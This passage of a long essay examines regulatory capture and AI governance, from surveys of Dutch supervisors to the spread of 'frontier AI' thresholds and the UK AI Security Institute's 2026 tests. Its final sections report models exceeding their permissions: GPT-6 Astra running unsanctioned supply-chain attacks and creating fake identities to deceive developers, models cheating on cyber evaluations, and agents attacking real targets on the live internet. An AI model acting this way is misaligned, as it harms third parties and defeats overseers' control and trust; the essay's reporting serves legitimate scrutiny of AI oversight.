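An indicator is useful only if captured agencies show it more often than others, and checking this requires an independent way of knowing which agencies are captured. Without one, almost any failure can be labelled cultural capture. Mishra, a former executive director of India's central bank, sees signs of cultural capture in a fraud at Punjab National Bank, where two employees of the jeweller Nirav Modi sat with a bank officer every day for years. On his account, the people who failed to notice were the branch's staff and an auditor, not regulators. Their failure may instead be a case of what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

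### What Dutch supervisors said about themselves

Few researchers have tried to measure cultural capture inside a regulator. Broulik studied officials who enforce competition law, looking for the conditions that Kwak described. Many of them, especially in the United States, seemed to identify with a community dominated by private practitioners, thought highly of those practitioners and knew them personally. This shows that practitioners had an opportunity to influence officials, but not that any decision changed. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture’s third face of power*, used ethnography to study digital trade agreements. This method can trace how an argument gains acceptance but cannot easily show how common the process is.

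For *I just cannot get you out of my head* (2014), Veltrop and de Haan sent an anonymous questionnaire to all the staff responsible for financial supervision at the Dutch central bank, where both of them worked, and at the country's financial markets authority. Their published fit statistics imply that roughly 250 people answered. The average respondent had worked in the financial industry for 4.9 years and as a supervisor for about six.

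The questionnaire measured how strongly supervisors identified with the industry. They reported how far they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and whether they said "we" or "they" when talking about the sector. They then rated their own performance as they thought their boss would rate it.

Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it slightly more. The correlation was 0.17, so years in the industry accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in identification. Veltrop and de Haan report that supervisors who identified more strongly with the industry rated their own performance lower. They describe this coefficient as negative but print it as 0.18, without a minus sign. The paper's other results are consistent with a negative coefficient. The link disappeared among supervisors who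 identified strongly with their own profession. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend building that professional identity, through training and professional associations, over trying to keep supervisors away from bankers.

The result on performance is weaker evidence of capture than it sounds. The performance questions covered whether supervisors completed their duties, not whether they were lenient with banks. A captured supervisor might complete every assigned task but avoid asking awkward questions. The self-ratings also had a correlation of only 0.17 with the formal appraisals that supervisors reported. Causation might also run the other way, if people who were unhappy in the job began to think more fondly of their old industry. The researchers tried to rule this out by using past industry experience, which can't be a result of present performance. But that works only if experience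 affects performance solely through identification with the industry, and people who spend years in a bank also learn how banks work.

Supervisors who had been in the job for many years identified with the industry as much as new ones did. This less prominent finding is more helpful in separating selection from influence. If regular dealings with bankers won supervisors over, identification should have risen with time in the job. The survey suggests instead that supervisors brought it from earlier jobs. But the survey was taken at a single point in time, and supervisors who came to like the industry most may have already left to work in it.

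Regulators' votes are better evidence of capture than their feelings. Veltrop and de Haan cite a 1986 study of the US Federal Communications Commission, which found that between 1955 and 1974 commissioners with experience in the industry supported its interests more than other commissioners did, throughout their time in office. But presidents choose the commissioners, and a president who wants lenient regulation has good reason to choose people from the industry. The commissioners' earlier jobs may have shaped their opinions, or presidents may have used industry experience to find people who already held those opinions.

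### Who sits on the committees

The best large-scale evidence on selection concerns advisers themselves. More than 75,000 people from outside the federal government serve on over 1,000 committees that advise American agencies. A 1972 law requires each committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view, but agency heads can generally dismiss members at will.

Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, tested whether advisory committees are politically balanced in practice. They randomly sampled more than 1,000 committee members over 21 years and four administrations, and estimated the members' views from their donations to political campaigns. The committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones.

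They also found that agencies were more likely to create and convene committees when the president's politics differed from those of the agency's permanent staff. Republican administrations relied more on outside advisers at agencies with liberal staff, such as the EPA, and Democratic administrations did so at agencies with more conservative staff, such as the Pentagon. They studied four cases closely. In two, on women in the armed forces and on lead poisoning in children, committees helped political appointees prevail over permanent staff. In the third, on the detention of migrant families, the staff blocked the committee's reforms. The fourth, on air quality, was still unsettled when they wrote.

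So a president's appointees often seek advice from people who are likely to agree with them. Social influence from developers does not explain well why a committee's politics change with the presidency. But the data provide little evidence of whether members' opinions changed after they joined a committee, or whether the choice of members altered the technical advice. The donation data also exclude people who do not donate, and party does not measure a member's sympathy for industry, since a Republican toxicologist may be harder on a chemical company than a Democratic colleague.

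Balance between political parties would not guarantee different ways of framing a problem either. ProMarket's *Regulatory Capture* describes research by Nicholas Short, Sophie Hill and Jacob Brown on "ideological capture", in which experts define the goals and values that regulators may consider. The researchers compared antitrust lawyers' views with the public's. A Democratic and a Republican lawyer may disagree about a merger but agree that only its effect on prices matters.

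### How many opinions a committee contains

Statistics offers a way to estimate what such shared assumptions cost. Suppose that n advisers each estimate the same quantity and that the committee uses the average. Let r be the correlation between any two advisers' errors: 0 if their errors are unrelated, and 1 if they always make exactly the same mistake. The committee then carries as much information as this number of independent advisers:

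n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twelve advisers count as twelve independent people when r is 0, just under six when r is 0.1, and only 1.8 (12 divided by 6.5) when r is 0.5. Making the committee larger would hardly help in the last case, because averaging cancels the mistakes peculiar to each person but leaves the mistake they all share. Even a thousand advisers would count as slightly less than two.

Such a committee also looks more reliable than it is. Suppose each adviser's estimate is typically off by 10 points, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5. The average is then typically off by about 7.4 points. The estimates cluster more closely than errors of that size would suggest, because the advisers share part of their error. A statistician who saw only the twelve estimates and assumed they were independent would expect the average to be off by about 2 points.

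Kwak suggests that agencies appoint devil's advocates and recruit regulators from more varied backgrounds. By the formula, a thirteenth adviser like the other twelve raises the committee's value only from 1.85 to 1.86. An equally accurate adviser whose errors are unrelated to theirs can raise it to 2.85, but only if the decision-maker gives her estimate about a third of the weight. If the committee averages all thirteen estimates equally, the value rises only to 2.1. An adviser with an independent view may therefore do more good by publishing a separate opinion than by having it averaged into a joint one.

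The formula assumes that all the original advisers are equally accurate, that every pair's errors are equally correlated, and that the committee averages numbers. Real committees also argue, which can be much better than averaging. At a meeting about a plant like Browns Ferry, one member who knew how the cables ran could correct all the others. Arguing can also be worse than averaging, if a confident member persuades the rest of something false.

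Nobody knows r for most advisory committees. Measuring it would require many past estimates whose true answers later became known, and advisers on rare accidents seldom have those. A high r would not show that anyone had influenced the advisers socially, because two people who had never met would make the same mistake if both relied on the same faulty test report from the developer.

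## 2023 to 2025: AI companies and governments adopt a common vocabulary

Advisers and developers can share categories as well as test reports. Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies, the researchers around them and several governments came to share three categories. "Frontier AI" refers to the models that deserve special attention. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. People who accept all three categories have already decided much about how to define the problem before they test any model.

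### Frontier AI

Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, traced the phrase "frontier AI" to news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese, that used it neutrally for the latest research. It began to imply danger in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to foundation models that might be able to do severe harm to public safety. A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a system trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of severe harm included helping an amateur make a biological weapon, spreading personalised disinformation, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and escaping human control.

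Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations, and a ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The day after the paper appeared, two of the GovAI authors advised the White House science office directly. One of them had earlier advised the British government on AI regulation and been an intern at Google DeepMind, according to *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2023).

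Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They also wrote that existing models did not yet appear to have the dangerous capabilities the paper described, so the category of frontier models depended on a forecast. Models were clearly improving quickly, but nobody had test results showing severe danger, so agreement about the category can't have come from such results.

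Governments took up the idea within weeks. On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised outside testing and better security, but their promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". Five days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. UKTN (2023) quotes a government definition that matches a July post on GovAI's website nearly word for word.

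President Biden's executive order of 30 October used another name, "dual-use foundation model", but listed three of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities, leaving out disinformation. It repeated the paper's description of models evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", changing only "and" to "or". Either somebody drafting the order had read the paper, or both texts drew on a common source.

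The British definition soon changed. By late October GO-Science (2023), the office of the government's chief scientific adviser, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, with no mention of danger. The Bletchley Declaration used much the same wording. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it on 1 November at an AI safety summit in England.

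The change means that a model can stop counting as a frontier model without becoming less dangerous. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen might be the best in the world this year and the tenth best in two years' time. It would still be a frontier model under GovAI's definition, but not under the government's. The newer definition is easier to apply, because models can be ranked on tests, whereas nobody can be sure beforehand which will prove dangerous. It also resembles the definition the companies had given for their Forum in July.

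Researchers in turn adopted the government's definition of "frontier AI". The current text of *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) takes its definition from the British science ministry. The European Union instead chose "general-purpose AI" for its AI Act, as LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes. In November 2026, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* still found no agreed definition of "frontier AI" and listed "hype" among the meanings people give the term.

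Governments adopted the name much faster than the powers the paper recommended. The British government drafted a bill that, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, would have made the companies' voluntary promises binding. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025.

### Capability thresholds

In September 2023 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, published a Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, which resemble the NIH's P1 to P4. If tests showed that a model had reached a given level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would pause unless it had stronger security and safeguards in place.

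Anthropic credited the approach to ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models. In the same month, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced a partnership with ARC Evals and noted that ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. The same small organisation had tested models for two companies, inspired the policy of one, and begun helping a government check both. ARC Evals may simply have been the best at this work, since few people had tried it.

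The idea spread through company and government documents. In October 2023 the British government recommended "responsible capability scaling" in its guidance for the Bletchley summit. OpenAI published its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

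The sentence about intolerable risk doesn't specify who decides what is intolerable, but the companies promised to set the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company didn't need any government to agree with its choice, but it had to explain that choice in public, which is more than the AEC did for the Fermi reactor in 1956.

A capability threshold also leaves open how much risk is acceptable, the question that Farmer's graph and the NRC's safety goals had tried to answer. A company that promises to act when its model can substantially help an amateur make a weapon has not said how likely an attack then becomes, how many people might die, or why the risk just below the threshold is acceptable. Three GovAI researchers, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, wrote in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that a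 limit on risk would be better in principle, but that nobody could yet estimate the risk reliably enough to enforce one. So they advised companies to choose a tolerable risk, derive capability thresholds from it, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They added that regulators had the most legitimacy to decide how much risk was too much.

That is a reasonable answer to a shortage of evidence, and the Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study shows the danger of false precision. But it leaves developers to make the value judgement until a government does. In November 2024, AISI, the British testing body, reported in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that it was working with industry, academics and other countries "to flesh out specific thresholds". California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, went beyond promises by requiring the largest developers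 to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it still let them choose the thresholds.

Thresholds have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards placed some burden on the company. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had kept its promise to add safeguards, but they could not tell whether that promise was strict enough.

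### Marginal risk

Marginal risk entered the debate mainly through a dispute about open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues complained that researchers studying misuse seldom asked what a criminal could already do with a search engine or a closed model. They proposed that analysts first identify the threat, then describe the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence of the risk the new model adds.

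An experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, shows why this comparison is useful. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Without the internet-only teams, a reader might have attributed every workable idea to the chatbot. The trial was small and could have missed a modest effect. It also used models from 2023, so it does not establish how much later models would help.

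In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the president, used marginal risk to assess open models. It recommended monitoring them but did not recommend restricting them at that time. A year later, some people who commented on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) still found the term "marginal risk" confusing.

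Companies meanwhile wrote the idea into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI included a similar provision in April 2025. In its February 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which a model can hardly do if an equivalent is already available.

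Each of these judgements can be correct while the total risk rises. Suppose that the chance of a deliberate epidemic is 1 per cent a year without any advanced model, and that five companies have similar models. The first release would raise the chance by 0.5 percentage points, and each later one by only 0.1, because most people who want a model's help to cause an epidemic would already have it. If all five companies release their models, the chance reaches 1.9 per cent. Yet each company can truthfully say that if it alone held back, the chance would fall by only 0.1 points. Those five reductions add up to 0.5 points, but the five releases together raise the chance by 0.9 points.

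The baseline can also drift, as it did for O-ring damage at Thiokol. If next year's analysts count those five models among existing tools, their baseline will be 1.9 per cent and they will assess only what a sixth model adds.

The companies had noticed the problem. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. There is a real argument for such a clause. A careful company that withholds a model while a careless one sells an equivalent may forgo the benefits and prevent almost no harm. But the careless company can use the same argument. Only someone with authority over all five can act on the 0.9.

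### Where the two sides met

Perrigo (2025) recounts in *Ground zero for AI safety* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street in May 2023 to discuss AI. The government had announced its £100 million taskforce the month before. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce was to build national capabilities and make Britain a world leader in foundation models, as well as set an example on safety. By September its emphasis had moved to evaluating risk.

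Its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". When he arrived in June, the ministry employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Eleven weeks later his team included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety nonprofits. Its seven advisers included three national-security officials, a family doctor, and Paul Christiano, who had once led a safety team at OpenAI. Hogarth thanked his colleagues for their "General Groves" energy, a reference to the general who ran the project that built the atomic bomb.

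The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* advertised the backing of leading AI companies. Some of those companies had promised access to their models, but the institute had no legal power to demand it. Evaluators interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* thought current testing practices suited the companies better than regulators or the public. Jade Leung, whom AISI lists as its vice-chair, helped lead the work on *Frontier AI Regulation* while she was at OpenAI.

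Hiring such people was hard to avoid, because a government whose testers all lacked experience with advanced models would have depended even more on the companies. But by the formula for correlated errors, if a company's testers, the nonprofits and the government's testers trained together and used the same methods, three reassuring reports might provide little more evidence than one.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024. Serena Oduro (2025), of the research group Data & Society, describes in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* how the institute's remit narrowed early on. At a workshop in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on "Society and Technology" for the consortium of organisations that would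 support the institute. Oduro asked that every group also consider problems such as discrimination. NIST did not take up the suggestion, and the Society and Technology group became "Safety & Security".

She is one participant with a clear view of how things should have gone, and NIST already had other work on bias. But the names of the groups are on record. A company that wanted to discuss whether its model could help a hacker had an obvious group to approach, while tenants organizing against automated refusals no longer had one. Governments later narrowed the remits further. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the commerce secretary described as industry's "primary point of contact" with the government.

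Leaders of AI companies were among the US Department of Homeland Security's advisers. The department's AI Safety and Security Board, announced in April 2024, had 22 members, 13 of whom ran companies. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The other members included civil-rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. The board advised on how power grids, transport and other essential services could use AI safely, a subject on which the companies had useful knowledge. In November 2024 it endorsed a set of voluntary responsibilities for everyone from chip suppliers to the operators of these services. Nobody had asked the board whether some services should do without AI, or whether its members' models were safe enough to sell. The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

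### What the studies found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academics, nine its control of information, and seven the cultural influence of its high status. The experts worried mostly about weak or absent regulation and about rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The counts don't measure how strong each channel of influence is, and a channel that works unnoticed would score low.

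In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of public testimony from six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She marked passages of a few lines, grouped them into themes, and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead in order to protect American values.

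In her best example, Altman said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among the "enormously productive uses" of AI, without that qualification. When asked to consider a pause in development, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Other examples fit her argument less well. An Nvidia executive told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker had used it four months earlier, at the first hearing. Leach also quotes a company founder on the contest with Chinese values at the fifth hearing, but Senator Chris Coons had raised the subject at the first. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies in private, or the ideas may already have been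 common in Washington. It's impossible to tell which from the hearings alone.

Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry. Her appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight appear only as industry representatives, and five more have present or past ties to industry. Three of those five, Gary Marcus, Margaret Mitchell and William Saunders, are well-known critics of the companies. In September 2023, Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, proposed that an independent body license advanced models, which one wouldn't expect from a senator resigned to the industry's wishes.

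The frontier frame mattered less outside Washington. For *Regulating AI* (2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues looked for AI committees in every American state, found 31, and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. They scored how deeply each report discussed benefits and risks in different sectors, and compared the risks with a catalogue drawn from academic research. The reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks, which they described briefly and vaguely, and they often missed harms that arise from how institutions use a system. Industry influence could explain this, but a committee told to find uses for AI in farming or schools would write much the same report without it, and an academic catalogue of risks will naturally be longer than a legislator's. *Regulating AI* also cites earlier research that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection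 laws.

Formal consultations provide the best evidence that companies did not capture officials by overwhelming them with technical citations that nobody else could match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used software to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil-society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study covered only written comments, not meetings or who chose the questions.

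The researchers who proposed the categories have their own culture, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities recruit people, teach them which risks matter most and reward work on those risks, and that many of these people then take jobs in companies, universities and government. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on one such forum, compares six terms and recommends "frontier AI" for work on the most advanced models, but cautions against limiting governance to those models.

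People who share a culture can still be right about a danger, and this culture is less uniform than it may look from outside. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found no consensus even on which research belongs to the field. But the study by Ahmed and colleagues offers an explanation of how advisers and companies could agree without lobbying, which is that people who already held similar views went to work on both sides.

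### The dispute over what the categories left out

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy in London, complained before the Bletchley summit that the government had let the industry set the agenda, and that most of the risks on it were imaginary. An essay in Scientific American called the White House commitments toothless and accused their signatories of hinting at an apocalypse instead of dealing with real harms. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) urged people to reject the term "frontier AI". The Society and Technology group and the summit's agenda support these critics. The critics are less persuasive on the White House commitments, which also covered bias, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated material.

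In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about catastrophe displaces worry about present harms. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or disinformation, which they continued to rank higher. Officials may behave differently, because a ministry that hires specialists in biological weapons has fewer positions left for specialists in housing discrimination.

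Defenders reply that the companies did not invent these fears. Philosophers and computer scientists had written about losing control of advanced AI years before OpenAI existed. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found the company, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so he didn't make the danger up to sell ChatGPT. His early warning does not show that he was right, and someone who believes a technology is both dangerous and inevitable has a convenient reason to build it first.

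Governments also had their own reasons for the new rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes the rules to deep concern about national security, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. Intelligence officials had worried about both long before they met any AI executives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a practical case that a government with few experts can watch the companies building frontier models because there are only a few of them. Seth Lazar argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* that people can think responsibly about future systems if they keep to those they can reasonably foresee.

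*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) objects to sorting everyone into two camps. AI companies were also divided. In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched an alliance to promote open models. Supporters of such models feared that licensing requirements would protect the largest closed companies from competition. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have legally required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI and Google had already published their own capability thresholds, so sharing a vocabulary with legislators did not commit them to accepting a law.

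Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he objected to the frontier category. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

The option of not building is still raised, but mostly outside official documents. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months, but none did. The Seoul commitments allowed for stopping only if a company found that it could not meet its own threshold. In October 2025 another public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who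 was one of the British taskforce's first seven advisers, signed both the letter and the 2025 statement.

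## 2026: whether outside judgement of AI systems stayed independent

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the companies whose models it tests used the same categories in 2026, but they did not always reach the same conclusions. On 28 September AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, which it had tested before public release. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model went beyond its instructions in simulated security tests and attacked software it had no permission to touch, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

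Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out what was in scope. Yet OpenAI, in its own safety overview, called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope".

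Both statements could be true, because the rate of completed attacks depends on how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 38 per cent of runs and succeeded one time in six, which gives 6.3 per cent, while Astra tried in 35 per cent and succeeded five times in six, which gives 29.2 per cent. Astra would then be slightly more obedient but much more dangerous. But AISI also found that Astra took several kinds of unauthorised action more often, including creating fake identities to deceive developers, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and a test that gave credit for asking would have favoured Astra.

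AISI ran the tests without the filters that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour, and acknowledged that signs of a simulation may have changed how the model behaved. The results therefore show what the model attempts without those filters and don't measure how safe the product is.

The assessment was independent in the most important sense, because AISI found against OpenAI and published the result where anyone could compare it with the company's account. But AFP had reported the start of Astra's release on 3 September, so the public learned of the finding more than three weeks after the first customers got the model.

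### What AISI depends on

The British government pays for AISI. A Bloomberg column carried by Mint puts its budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A New York Times article in The Indian Express reports that staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, that many gave up far larger salaries at AI companies, and that some call the job a "tour of duty".

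That phrase suggests they expect to leave, and a tester who hopes to return to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. She may also improve her prospects by finding a flaw the company missed. A move between a company and a government testing body shows that people on the two sides know each other, but not that anyone's judgement changed.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and as of May 2026 it might soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale probably cost him a great deal. It removed his financial interest in the company but not any beliefs about AI that had led him to invest.

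AISI mostly chooses its own questions within the remit the government gave it. It also designs its own tests, unlike the American pesticide office that had to ask Alar's manufacturer for more studies. But the companies supply the models and don't tell AISI how they trained them. AISI can find a failure by testing, but without that information it has more trouble working out why the failure happened or whether the developer trained the model to do well on similar tests.

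Confidentiality is harder to assess. The staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good reason to withhold some results, since publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help criminals. But outsiders can't tell whether AISI withheld a particular result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. The Bloomberg columnist reports that staff talk privately about their worries over new systems, and that many want more government intervention. If so, AISI's published work may understate how worried its staff are.

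AISI nevertheless publishes findings that companies would rather not read. In its 2026 posts, it reported that models cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capability, and described a new way to break the strongest AI defences. It also announced a partnership with Microsoft. On 12 October AISI set out its view of the best technical practice for companies building frontier models, and described how it would work with industry to develop that practice. Japan's nuclear regulator had accepted a method for calculating tsunami heights that the electricity companies helped to write. AISI runs a milder form of that risk if it helps to write a practice and later has to judge whether the practice is good enough.

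### An accident during a test

The institute also investigated itself. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* describes a security exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several AI agents, which are models that can take a series of actions by themselves. In 10 of those runs, about 8 per cent, an agent acted without permission on the live internet and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took some.

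AISI disclosed the incident in detail, and in October published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI was more open than the AEC had been about the Fermi reactor. But AISI, like the companies, had now let an agent loose by mistake. When it next decides how severely to describe a company's accident, it will know that readers may apply the same words to its own. An outside inquiry into the incident would have avoided this difficulty.

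### Reaching the prime minister

AISI published its most alarming result of the year on 1 December. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the design. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

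That confidence applies only to the conditions of the test, which favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits AISI published. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

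A security institute that depends on public money has a motive to find threats, even if it is independent of the companies. AISI disclosed an error that made its result less impressive, which is some evidence that this motive did not determine what it reported.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is relevant to the danger from the product, but it is less reassuring if someone steals the model or, as AISI's testers have repeatedly done, finds a way around the safeguards.

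The same article reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the findings before he called publicly for a limit that would keep AI under human control. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written to him on 29 November, and the Prime Minister's Office published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. By contrast, the report by the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 came out 25 years later.

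AISI had an unusually direct route to the prime minister. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* notes that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and a former OpenAI employee, became Keir Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025. It also reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had become the institute's interim director. Leung's two posts made it more likely that a prime minister would hear about an adverse finding. They also meant that he could hear both the evidence and advice on how to weigh it from AISI, so a minister who wanted to know what its tests left out would have needed to ask someone else.

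ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quotes the four guardrails that Burnham proposed to other governments. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. This would give the experts a substantive role, but it assumes that the developers are going ahead. It leaves politicians, or no one, to decide whether a particular system should be built.

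### Seventeen days without access

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official explained to Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that these were American companies, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

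Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model and, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, did not explain why. De Zoete had already acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He stressed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with the companies.

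Politico's report appeared on 24 September, and AISI published its criticism of Astra four days later. The institute had probably prepared the paper well before then, but it could have delayed publication while its access to American models was in doubt. Its decision to publish anyway is stronger evidence of independence than it would have been if that access had been secure.

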